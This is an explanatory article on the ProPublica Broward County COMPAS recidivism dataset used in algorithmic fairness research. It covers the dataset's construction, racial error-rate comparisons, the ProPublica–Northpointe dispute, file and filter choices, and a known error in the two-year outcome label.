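# The Broward County COMPAS recidivism dataset in algorithmic fairness research: covariates, protected attributes and sampling choices

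## What the Broward County COMPAS data are and why fairness researchers use them

The Broward County COMPAS data are public records on people whom the authorities in Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014 for their risk of re-offending. ProPublica, an American non-profit news organisation, assembled the records for an investigation that it published in 2016. The scores came from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial risk assessment tool from the company Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant. The reporters wanted to know how often the tool was right and whether its mistakes fell equally on Black and white defendants. They concluded that the mistakes fell unequally, which the company disputed, and put their data online for anyone to check.

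The records have since become one of the most used datasets in research on algorithmic fairness, which studies whether predictive models treat groups of people differently and how to measure and reduce any difference. A typical experiment trains a model to predict who will be arrested again and then compares its errors across racial groups. Before training the model, the researcher has to decide which people to keep, what counts as re-offending, which variables the model may use, how to record race and how to draw the sample, and each decision can change the results.

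### COMPAS and its scores

Judges, probation officers and parole officers in the United States increasingly consult software that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again, and COMPAS is among the most widely used such products. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, most defendants in Broward County answer a COMPAS questionnaire when the jail books them. From the answers, the software gave each pretrial defendant at least three scores, for the risks of recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court. Fairness research mostly concerns the recidivism score.

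The questionnaire has 137 items, and outside researchers have sometimes taken that to be the number of inputs to the risk score. equivant disputes this in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to an article the journal published in January 2018. The company says the great majority of the items are "needs factors", which bear on a person's needs under supervision and are not used to predict risk.

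The data include a decile score from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest risk. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A decile is a rank, so a score of 8 places a defendant in the eighth tenth of the reference population that the company used to set the scale. It does not mean an 80% chance of re-offending. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a 2016 reanalysis by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp of the Black and white defendants in Broward County, reports that about 32% of the people with a low score had a new arrest within two years, compared with 55% of those with a medium score and 75% of those with a high one.

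Broward County used the score mainly to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial, but it also seems to have affected sentencing. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, a study of more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS, found that people rated low risk were much less likely to be sentenced to confinement than comparable people had been earlier. This complicates any test of the score, because a person in jail has fewer days in which to be arrested again. It is unclear whether the county still uses COMPAS. Broward's pretrial programme was one of 33 that answered the state survey for OPPAGA's *County Pretrial Release Programs* (2025). The report names nine of the ten risk assessment tools in use in 2024, and COMPAS is not among those nine.

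### How ProPublica built the data

ProPublica's reporters picked Broward County because it is a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS in pretrial decisions and because Florida has strong open-records laws. They filed a public records request with the county sheriff's office and obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. They discarded assessments made at parole, probation or other later stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial.

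To check whether the COMPAS predictions came true, the reporters needed each person's criminal history from before and after the screening. They downloaded around 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and followed each person through 1 April 2016. Because no common identification number linked the clerk's records to the COMPAS scores, the reporters matched the two by first name, last name and date of birth, as Florida State University researchers had done in a 2010 validation study of COMPAS in the same county.

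Matching records by name and date of birth goes wrong when a clerk mistypes either one. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found 15 wrong matches, an error rate of 3.75% (±1.8 percentage points). If the same rate held in the file that most researchers use, about 270 of its 7,214 rows would join one person's score to another person's record. This error rate is small compared with the racial gaps that made the data famous, but it is large enough to matter when comparing two models whose accuracy differs by one percentage point.

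Data on time in custody came from two further sources, the sheriff's jail records for January 2013 to April 2016 and prison records from the Florida Department of Corrections website. Defendants spent an average of 623 days out of custody during the follow-up. The dataset uses the sheriff's race categories, which are Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and "Other" (343 cases).

The reporters then had to work out which arrest had led to each screening, since the COMPAS records did not include this information. They accepted a case if its arrest date or charge date fell within 30 days of the assessment. They counted a new arrest within two years as re-offending if the crime was committed after the one that led to the screening. They took the two-year period from Northpointe's guide for practitioners.

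To analyze errors, ProPublica removed people with less than two years of follow-up. The resulting two-year file, compas-scores-two-years.csv, covers 7,214 people, but it includes too many with a new arrest because ProPublica applied the cut unevenly. The regressions also needed details of the original case, so the reporters used a smaller filtered file of 6,172 people for them. ProPublica's public repository, *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, contains these files, the analysis notebook and a database of criminal histories, jail and prison time, demographics and risk scores. Most researchers start from the two-year file rather than the database. In *Predicting Crime*, a teaching case study that replicates the published tables, the two-year file loads with 53 columns and one row per defendant.

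### Counting errors by race

To test the accuracy of COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, ProPublica treated a low score as a prediction of no new arrest and a medium or high score as a prediction of one. It based this cutoff on a statement in Northpointe's guide that medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies than low scores". The reporters then cross-tabulated predictions and outcomes for each racial group. The method came from a 2006 study of another tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army's correctional services. He found that the tool wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans and 27.7% of white people as high risk.

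The counts for the two largest groups in the two-year file, with the measures that follow from them, are these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
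| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, regardless of score. Among Black defendants, 1,901 (532 + 1,369) of 3,696 had a new arrest, or 51.4%. Among white defendants, 966 of 2,454 did, or 39.4%. These are rates of arrest, which depend on policing as well as conduct.

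The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had rated medium or high risk. It was 44.8% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had rated low risk. It was 28.0% for Black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 47.7% for white defendants (461 of 966).

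Positive predictive value is the share of defendants with a medium or high score who went on to have a new arrest. It was 63.0% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59.1% for white defendants (505 of 854). Readers of the original coverage can easily confuse this measure with accuracy. ProPublica wrote that the score "correctly predicted an offender's recidivism 61 percent of the time", but the 61% was the positive predictive value for all defendants together. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that came true. Calculated from the same counts, it was 65.4% overall, 63.8% for Black defendants and 67.0% for white defendants.

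Fairness researchers use such quantities to define conditions that a model can meet or fail. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, regardless of outcomes. COMPAS fails it in Broward County, where 58.8% of Black defendants and 34.8% of white defendants have a medium or high score. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. COMPAS fails this too, because the false positive rates differ by 21 percentage points and the false negative rates by 20.

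### The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe

ProPublica based its case on the error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did have a new arrest, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants. The pattern was similar for the score that predicts violent crime, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

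The groups differ in age and criminal record, which could explain the difference in their scores. To test this, the reporters fitted a logistic regression to the filtered file, predicting a medium or high score from race, sex, age, number of prior offences, severity of the charge and later re-arrest. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by about 1.6. For a man between 25 and 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest, the predicted probability of a higher score is about 18% if he is white and about 26% if he is Black. The published story reported the ratio of these two probabilities as "45 percent more likely".

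Northpointe rejected the analysis in a letter to ProPublica and defended the accuracy of its test. William Dieterich and colleagues at the company made the statistical case in a 2016 report. Similar shares of Black and white defendants with higher scores went on to re-offend, and the score distinguished future re-offenders from other defendants about equally well in both groups. On this view, a score is fair if it means the same thing for defendants of any group.

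Flores and colleagues, who had no part in making COMPAS and stated that they were not advocating for it, independently reached the same conclusion. For the 5,278 Black and white defendants in the filtered file, they calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. The AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants, where 0.5 is chance. Re-arrest rates for Black and white defendants were also close within each band: 35% and 29% in the low band, 56% and 53% in the medium band, and 75% and 73% in the high band. In a regression that predicted re-arrest from age, sex and race, being Black raised the odds by 45%. Adding the decile score to the model reduced this to 9%, which was no longer statistically significant.

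ProPublica had reported something similar. Its measure of how well the score ranked defendants was 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants, and ProPublica noted that predictive accuracy was consistent between races. The two sides therefore agreed on more of the numbers than the tone of their exchange suggests.

Flores and colleagues raised several objections of varying strength to the reporters' method. They pointed out that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, while the reporters had tested it on people awaiting trial. That is a fair criticism of Broward County, which applied the scale to such people, but it does not make the measured error rates wrong for that use. Flores and colleagues also complained that the reporters had used a later event, re-arrest, to predict an earlier one, the score. The order would matter if the regression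 were meant to explain how COMPAS arrives at a score, but the regression is still valid as a description of who received higher scores among people with similar records and outcomes.

Flores and colleagues objected mainly that ProPublica had forced a three-band scale into two categories, which they thought discredited its finding on false positives and false negatives. Their own recalculation does not support this objection, because Black defendants have the higher false positive rate and white defendants the higher false negative rate at both possible cutoffs. With the cutoff between low and medium, false positive rates were 42% for Black and 22% for white defendants, and false negative rates were 28% and 50%. With the cutoff between medium and high, false positive rates fell to 14% and 5%, while false negative rates rose to 62% and 80%.

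Both sets of figures are calculated correctly from the file, but they use different denominators. The file contains 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants who had a medium or high score and no new arrest. Among all defendants with no new arrest, these groups make up 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants, which is the comparison the reporters relied on. Among all defendants with a medium or high score, they make up 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. By this second comparison, which is Northpointe's, the tool erred slightly more often against white defendants. A defendant who will not re-offend has reason to care about the first percentage, but a judge can act only on the second, because the judge knows the defendant's score and not whether the defendant will re-offend.

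The conflict also arises outside COMPAS. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes that, except in trivial cases, no method can satisfy every kind of fairness at once, and it identifies differing base rates between groups as a major complication in practice. In Broward County the base rates are 51% and 39%, and a formula links this difference to the gap in error rates. Someone who wants equal error rates in these data will generally have to accept either scores that mean different things for different groups or a less accurate model.

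Northpointe's standard is also harder to meet than the comparison by race suggests. A high score in Broward County meant roughly the same risk of re-offending for Black and white defendants, but a higher risk for men than for women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women with a high score re-offended within two years. In regressions by Flores and colleagues, a woman's odds of a new arrest were about 0.6 times those of a man of the same age, race and decile score. Northpointe sells a version of the test for women, but the county did not use it.

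### Why the data became a standard test

Before 2016, outsiders had almost no data for studying racial bias in American risk scores. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 risk assessment methods in 2013 and found that most had been validated in only one or two studies, often by the people who developed them. When ProPublica asked Desmarais about research on racial bias, she answered, "The data do not exist." The Broward County files supplied some of the missing data, and anyone could download them for free without applying. Within months, Flores and colleagues reran the analysis with the reporters' code and published a rebuttal.

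The files also suit machine learning research. They fit on any laptop, and each row describes a real person, with a recorded race, a short list of easily understood variables and a yes-or-no outcome. Two racial groups are large enough to compare, and their base rates differ enough that definitions of fairness conflict. Researchers can test whether a method meant to equalise error rates closes a visible gap, and can immediately see how much accuracy it loses.

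Researchers also use the data because the public dispute over COMPAS made them well known. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) says that ProPublica's investigation helped to propel interest and research in algorithmic fairness. An author who tests a new method on the Broward County records can assume that readers know the story, and can compare the result with the published error rates of a tool that affected people's liberty. Each paper that uses the data also gives later papers another result to compare with, so researchers keep using the data even though critics argue that they make a poor benchmark.

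## Choosing the file and the rows

ProPublica's repository holds several files about the same group of defendants, so "the COMPAS dataset" in a paper could mean any of them. The files differ in which defendants they include and in what each row represents. A researcher who picks the wrong file can count the same person several times or leave out most of the people who were re-arrested.

### The files

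| File | Rows | What one row stands for |
|---|---|---|
| compas.db | several tables | a person, a charge, a score or a stay in custody, depending on the table |
| compas-scores-raw.csv (raw-score file) | 60,843 | one person's score on one risk scale |
| compas-scores.csv (full file) | 11,757 | a person scored before trial |
| compas-scores-two-years.csv (two-year file) | 7,214 | a person scored before trial, with a two-year outcome |
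| compas-scores-two-years-violent.csv | 4,743 | the same, with violent re-arrest as the outcome |
| cox-parsed.csv (survival file) | 13,419 | a period in which a person was free and could be arrested |

ProPublica calls the database compas.db the main dataset, but users must build their own tables from it. Cynthia Rudin and colleagues did so in 2018 to check the quality of the variables and create new ones.

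The raw-score file is the largest of the spreadsheets. Baselight's copy, *danofer compass*, has 60,843 rows and 28 columns, with three rows, one per risk scale, for each of 20,281 assessments. The county assessed some people more than once, so there are more assessments than people. The file includes marital status, custody status, recommended supervision level, language and the agency that made the assessment, none of which are in the two-year file. It does not include re-arrest. To test whether marital status helps predict re-arrest, a researcher has to join the two files by name and date of birth, which risks the same wrong matches that ProPublica made.

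Researchers can easily mistake rows in the raw-score file for people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that a model can be made fairer without becoming less accurate. They describe their 60,789 observations as individuals, but the county scored only 18,610 people in the two years. The number of observations and the variables they list, including agency, language and marital status, fit the raw-score file. If that is their source, most people appear three times or more, and any test that treats the rows as independent will make the findings look more certain than they are.

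The full file has one row per person and 47 columns. It flags any later re-arrest but has no two-year label, and it lacks the data on prison time needed to calculate one. It also contains the decile score twice, in identical columns, as Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, a survey with a detailed datasheet on COMPAS. The file suits someone who wants to study the scores or, by combining it with the database, set a different follow-up rule.

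The violent-recidivism file needs more care because ProPublica left out everyone whose new arrest was for a non-violent crime. These people had no violent re-arrest and belong in the comparison group. ProPublica calculated its own error rates for the violence score on a different sample of 6,454 people, which it did not release as a ready-made file. In that sample, 736 people (11.4%) had a new arrest for a violent crime, compared with 652 of the 4,020 people (16.2%) in the released file after ProPublica's further filters. The base rate is higher in the released file largely because the denominator excludes people re-arrested for non-violent crimes.

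Researchers use both versions. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) uses the 4,020 cases. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) starts from a violent-crime version with 6,172 rows, 88.8% of them labeled "positive". If "positive" means no violent re-arrest, the rate of violent re-arrest is 11.2%, close to the figure in ProPublica's larger sample. Accuracy figures from the two papers are not comparable, because a model that predicted no violence for anyone would be right 84% of the time on the 4,020 cases and 89% of the time on the 6,172 rows.

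ProPublica made the survival file for a Cox model, a regression that estimates how quickly people are re-arrested while they are free. Someone who goes to jail and comes out again gets a new row for each period of freedom. D-Lab's *Bias in the algorithm*, a rerun of ProPublica's notebook, loads 13,419 rows and removes 32 in which the period ends before it starts. ProPublica's model used 13,344 rows for 10,314 people. An ordinary classifier trained on this file would give extra weight to people who had been in and out of jail. A matching file, cox-violent-parsed.csv, covers violent crime.

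### From 18,610 people to 5,278

| People left | Who they are | Left out at this step | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,610 | everyone scored in 2013 and 2014 | | |
| 11,757 | people scored before trial | 6,853 | scored at parole, probation or another stage |
| 10,331 | people with usable records | 1,426 | 756 person IDs missing without explanation; 719 people with no case record; 49 people are in both groups |
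| 7,214 | the two-year file | 3,117 | almost all had too little follow-up and no new arrest |
| 6,172 | the filtered file | 1,042 | almost all failed the 30-day test on screening and arrest |
| 5,278 | Black and white defendants only | 894 | 509 Hispanic, 343 "Other", 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants |

ProPublica applied its follow-up rule only to people with no new arrest, so they make up all but two of the 3,117 people removed in the cut to 7,214. The two-year file therefore has 998 too many re-arrested people, which distorts the outcome label. The last drop results from the researcher's own decision about race, and ProPublica did not make that drop in its regressions.

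### ProPublica's row filters

ProPublica's notebook reduces the two-year file to the filtered file with four conditions. Responsibly's *Demo*, a Python version of the notebook, repeats the reasons for them, and loaders in software toolkits such as AIF360 apply the same four:

- The screening must fall within 30 days of the arrest, before or after. Otherwise ProPublica assumed that it had attached the wrong offence to the score.
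- The recidivism flag must not be −1, which is ProPublica's code for a person with no matching case.
- The charge must not be an ordinary traffic offence, because such offences do not lead to jail.
- The score category must not be "N/A".

The 30-day test accounts for at least 1,040 of the 1,042 people removed, because the two-year file already excludes people with no matching case or no valid score, and the traffic condition removes two rows. The test also removes anyone with no arrest date, since a missing value fails the comparison.

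The test removes about 14% of both Black and white defendants, so it hardly changes the racial make-up of the file. However, COMPAS overpredicted more among the people removed than among those who stay. Of the 521 Black defendants removed, 66% had a medium or high score but only 46% had a new arrest, compared with 58% and 52% of the 3,175 who stay. The 351 white defendants removed also had higher scores than those who stay (45% medium or high, against 33%), but their re-arrest rate was only slightly higher. This pattern would be expected if some of the removed defendants' scores were joined to the wrong records, though it does not prove that they were.

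Removing them makes COMPAS look slightly better on some measures and slightly worse on others:

| | Two-year file | Filtered file |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, Black defendants | 51.4% | 52.3% |
| Base rate, white defendants | 39.4% | 39.1% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 22.0% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 28.0% | 28.5% |
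| False negative rate, white defendants | 47.7% | 49.6% |

The choice of file changes no figure by more than about 2.5 percentage points, and the racial gaps remain, so it hardly matters to the argument between ProPublica and Northpointe. It can matter in a methods paper, however. If a new method lowers the false positive rate for Black defendants to 42% on the filtered file, and the author compares this with the published 45%, the whole improvement may come from the filter.

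ProPublica needed the filtered file for regressions that included the charge. The same reason applies to any model that uses the current charge as a predictor. The case for discarding 1,042 people is weaker for a model that uses only age and prior offences.

### Faults in the records

Filtering does not fix all the known faults in the original files. ProPublica has not updated the files since 2017, according to Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*. The economist Matias Barenstein catalogued most of the faults in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*.

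The two-year file omits the last 756 person IDs in the full file, 11002 to 11757, and nobody has explained why. The IDs do not run in date order, and many of the missing people were screened early enough to have two years of follow-up. Barenstein also left them out of his corrected file, to keep it comparable with ProPublica's. Anyone who rebuilds the two-year data from the database has to decide whether to include them. Including them will make the total differ from the 7,214 people in ProPublica's two-year file.

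ProPublica found no case or arrest that matched the score for 719 people, 6.1% of the full file. It dropped them from the two-year file but kept them in the 6,454-person sample it used to calculate violent-crime error rates. Leaving them out is reasonable because researchers cannot tell from the file whether they were re-arrested. Their exclusion would bias the results only if people with untraceable records differ from the rest, which researchers cannot determine from the data.

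Another 688 people in the full file have more than one screening date. ProPublica kept one date for each, and Barenstein did not work out how it chose. The choice determines both their score and the day their two years begin. These people make up about 6% of the file, so the choice is unlikely to change an overall error rate much.

The wrong matches, 3.75% of the cases ProPublica checked, are harder to handle because nobody can tell which rows they affect. A wrong match can give a person someone else's re-arrest or hide a real one, and either mistake limits how accurate any model can appear.

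The number of screenings also falls sharply in June and July 2013. The same gap appears in the raw-score file, so it was probably already in the county's data. Barenstein compared the few people screened in those months with everyone else and found them similar, except that they had waited longer between jail and screening, an average of 3.3 days compared with 0.6. The gap should have little effect on a study unless it splits the data by date.

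*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports 6,395 rows with at least one missing value. Most of these rows are valid, because the columns that describe a new offence are empty for anyone who did not have one. Deleting incomplete rows before choosing columns would remove everyone with no new arrest, so it is safer to choose the columns first.

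### How papers blur the choice

The best-known mismatch is in Chouldechova's influential *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), where she derived the formula that links differing base rates to unequal error rates. She writes that she applied the same processing and filtering as ProPublica and kept only Black and white defendants, which left 6,150 people, 3,696 Black and 2,454 white. Those are exactly the totals in the unfiltered two-year file. Applying the notebook's four conditions would have left 5,278.

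Her description is defensible, because ProPublica used the 7,214 people for its error rates and the 6,172 for its regressions. "The same filtering as ProPublica" can therefore mean either sample. The formula is algebraic and does not depend on the file, but anyone who reproduces her charts from the filtered file will get slightly different numbers.

It is sometimes harder to tell which file later papers used. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) also reports following ProPublica, but has 6,128 people, 44 fewer than the filtered file. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) keeps Black and white defendants, selects seven columns, drops rows with missing values and ends up with 5,050 people. That is 228 fewer Black and white defendants than the filtered file contains and 1,100 fewer than the two-year file contains. Neither paper's description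 explains the difference. *Exploring Equality* (2025) clearly starts from all 7,214 people.

Even careful collections mix filtered and unfiltered versions of the data. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which presents a corpus of fairness datasets, lists three COMPAS entries separately, an improvement on using a single name for all of them. But its general two-year entry has the 6,172 rows left after filtering, while its violent-crime entry has the 4,743 rows present before filtering.

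In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 69 publications that used COMPAS and found several versions of the data in use. Ten publications did not give enough information to reconstruct how they handled race. Across all the datasets in the study, only 39% of 280 experiments came with source code.

They also tested how undocumented choices can affect model rankings, using records of a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing. They prepared the data in seven ways found in published papers, varying the file version and the coding of the protected attribute, and ranked the same 13 models each time. Rankings by predictive performance agreed fairly well between versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, but rankings by equalized odds barely agreed, with an average of 0.04. COMPAS rankings may not be as unstable, because this was a different dataset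 and much of the variation came from how the papers defined the protected groups. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a fairness comparison would hold with a different file.

A paper that uses the Broward County data should give the exact file name and say whether the file came from ProPublica or from someone else's copy. It should list every row filter in the order applied, including how it handled missing values and racial groups, with the number of people left after each. Simson and colleagues also ask for the preprocessing code, even when the processed data are available. Reporting how many people in the sample had a new arrest within two years also makes the sample easy to check. The count is 3,251 of 7,214 in the two-year file and 2,809 of 6,172 in the filtered file. For Black and white defendants alone, it is 2,867 of 6,150 before the filters and 2,483 of 5,278 after them.

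## Choosing and correcting the outcome label

Most studies of the Broward County data predict two-year recidivism, but the files also support broader and narrower outcomes, and some researchers predict the COMPAS score itself. The two-year label contains an error that raises the share of people with a new arrest from about 36% to 45%. Deleting 998 rows corrects most of this error, but studies published as late as October 2026 still use the label as ProPublica released it.

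### The available outcomes

| Outcome | Positive cases | What counts as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year recidivism (two_year_recid) | 3,251 of 7,214 (45.1%) | a new arrest for a crime within two years of screening |
| Any recidivism (is_recid) | 3,471 of 7,214 (48.1%) | a new arrest at any time before the records end |
| Violent recidivism | 736 of 6,454 (11.4%) | a new arrest for a violent crime within two years |
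| COMPAS score | 3,317 of 7,214 (46.0%) | a medium or high score, whatever happened later |

The labels for two-year recidivism and any recidivism (is_recid) differ for only 220 people, whose new arrest came more than two years after screening. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* mistakenly describes is_recid as a two-year label. The is_recid label is harder to interpret because follow-up varies, so a model trained on it partly learns how long ProPublica followed each person. Someone screened in January 2013 had about 39 months of follow-up, while someone screened in March 2014 had about 24.

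### Predicting the score instead of the arrest

A model trained on re-arrest estimates who will be arrested again, while one trained on the COMPAS score estimates the score COMPAS would assign, including any errors. The score is the right outcome for an audit of COMPAS. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses it to estimate how much race, sex and age affect the score directly and how much they affect it through criminal history and the charge.

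A model trained to imitate the COMPAS score gives different results from one trained to predict re-arrest, even on the same data. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) trained one of each. Both models add up a separate contribution from each variable, so one model's contributions can be subtracted from the other's. The effect of prior offences was similar in both models, as was the effect of age between 20 and 70. But the imitation model assigned higher risk to Black defendants and to women, and lower risk to white defendants and to men, than the re-arrest model did. It also predicted low risk for people aged 18 and 19, while the re-arrest model predicted the highest risk for the young. This last difference rests on few people, since only 3% of the sample was between 18 and 20.

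*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) tested whether the COMPAS score predicts re-arrest better than it predicts characteristics it should not measure, such as being under 25 or being Black. The AUC was 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. Coston then rescaled the score separately for each outcome and compared the prediction errors. The test did not establish that the score predicts re-arrest better than it predicts being under 25. It also failed for race, but narrowly, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. A failed test is inconclusive, so it does not show that COMPAS merely identifies young defendants, but the results suggest that a model trained to imitate the score will reproduce much besides the risk of re-arrest.

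The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on whether the outcome is re-arrest or the COMPAS score. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report a model with 86% accuracy, but their outcome is a decile score of 5 or more, so the figure measures agreement with COMPAS. It is not comparable to the 65% accuracy that COMPAS achieves against re-arrest. When they constrained a model to satisfy demographic parity, its accuracy for Black people fell from 76% to 53%. They argue that such a drop is not a real loss, because the outcome is itself biased. That may be right, but accuracy measured against the score cannot show whether predictions of re-arrest, or of crime, became better or worse.

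### The 998 extra people

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Matias Barenstein describes how he found the error in the two-year label by plotting the number of people by screening date. ProPublica's arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so anyone screened after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up and should not be in a two-year file.

ProPublica's rule let some of them in. It kept a person who met either of two conditions:

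- the person had at least two years of follow-up outside jail and prison; or
- the person had a new arrest within two years.

A person screened in September 2014 who had a new arrest in 2015 met the second condition and stayed in the file, while someone screened that month with no new arrest met neither condition and was dropped. The same rule applied to everyone screened after the cutoff, so the file included 998 people from that period who all had a new arrest and no comparable people without one.

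Of the people screened in each quarter from the start of 2013 to March 2014, between 35% and 38% had a new arrest. The figure rises to 99% in the second quarter of 2014 and 100% in the last two quarters. The second-quarter figure is below 100% because ProPublica kept people without a new arrest who were screened on 1 April.

Barenstein corrected the file by dropping everyone screened after 1 April 2014, which left 6,216 people. ProPublica's filtered file of 6,172 people is a different sample and still contains the error.

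The table shows how correcting the two-year file changes the COMPAS results. As before, a medium or high score counts as a prediction of re-arrest. Arrows point from the two-year file's results to those from the corrected file.

| | All defendants | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 → 6,216 | 3,696 → 3,139 | 2,454 → 2,132 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 2,035 → 1,412 | 1,369 → 969 | 505 → 330 |
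| New arrest, low score | 1,216 → 841 | 532 → 375 | 461 → 314 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 1,282 | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low score | 2,681 | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 45.1% → 36.2% | 51.4% → 42.8% | 39.4% → 30.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% → 52% | 63% → 55% | 59% → 49% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% → 37.3% | 28.0% → 27.9% | 47.7% → 48.8% |
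| Accuracy | 65.4% → 65.8% | 63.8% → 62.4% | 67.0% → 68.9% |

The repair cannot change the false positive rate, because that rate uses only people with no new arrest and the repair removes none of them. The false negative rate uses only people with a new arrest, so removing 998 of them could have changed it a lot. But it barely changes, because 62% of those removed had a medium or high score, compared with 63% of the others with a new arrest.

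Positive predictive value combines people with and without a new arrest, so it depends on the base rate. If *p* is the base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, then

PPV = (1 − FNR) × *p* / [(1 − FNR) × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)].

If the error rates stay at 32% and 37%, lowering *p* from 0.451 to 0.362 lowers the positive predictive value from 0.61 to 0.52. In the corrected file, a medium or high score is therefore only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The decile score at which a new arrest becomes more likely than not also rises, from about 5 to about 7.

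ProPublica's main finding holds, since the gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants hardly change. Northpointe's defence becomes slightly weaker, because the gap in positive predictive value grows from about 4 percentage points to 6. The gap in accuracy doubles, from 3.2 points to 6.5, although overall accuracy barely changes. Removing people with a new arrest lowers accuracy for Black defendants and raises it for white defendants, because COMPAS is right more often about Black defendants who have a new arrest than about those who do not, and the reverse is true for white defendants.

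These results are for COMPAS, whose scores predate the file. A new model learns from the label, so the error can affect it more. The two-year file has 1.44 times as many people with a new arrest as it should. If the extra people resemble the others with a new arrest, a logistic regression trained on the file will overestimate everyone's odds of re-arrest by a factor of about 1.44. Someone whose true probability is 41% will get a predicted probability of 50%. With the usual cutoff of 50%, the model will label more people as future recidivists, and its false positive rate will rise.

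### How later studies handle the error

The error went unnoticed for three years. Barenstein points out that Northpointe's reply to ProPublica and the reanalysis by Flores and colleagues both used the inflated data, so the re-arrest rates they reported for each score are too high.

Some papers continued to use the original label after the correction was published. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), which tests a method that can decline to classify difficult cases, uses the filtered file with the uncorrected count of 2,809 recorded recidivists among 6,172 people. The method controls errors separately among people with and without recorded recidivism, so the extra recidivists should matter less than they would in a study of predictive value. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) calls the outcome balanced, based on a split of 45% to 55%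 that becomes 36% to 64% in the corrected file. It also acknowledges that critics have found measurement errors in the data.

Uneven follow-up does less harm when it affects only the training data. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons, with a five-year outcome. Its training data include everyone released from 2010 to 2014, but only known recidivists from 2015 to 2018, much like ProPublica's file. The researchers found that including these later recidivists gave higher accuracy than training on the complete years alone. They tested the model on everyone released in 2019, all of whom they could follow for five years, so uneven follow-up could not distort the test. Splitting ProPublica's file at random puts the error in both the training and the test data.

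Another solution is to predict the time until a new arrest. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, followed 8,690 Black and white defendants from their first release. Of these, 2,410 were arrested again during that period of freedom. The other 6,280 stayed in the analysis until they returned to custody without a new offence or the records ended. This method can include people with short follow-up without assuming their two-year outcome.

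The analysis by Han and colleagues also shows how much the length of follow-up can matter. Among defendants with a low score, Black defendants had new arrests sooner and more often than white defendants, but the difference became statistically detectable only after about nine months, so a study that stopped at six months would have reported no clear difference. The difference may have begun earlier, and a larger sample might have shown it sooner, because detecting it requires enough arrests. Han and colleagues found no detectable difference in the medium and high bands.

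### The cutoff date

Dropping people screened after 1 April 2014 still leaves a smaller inconsistency in who was kept in the data. ProPublica required two years of follow-up for people without a new arrest, and counted only time outside jail and prison. A person screened in February 2014 who then spent three months in jail had less than two years outside by April 2016, so ProPublica kept that person only if they had a new arrest.

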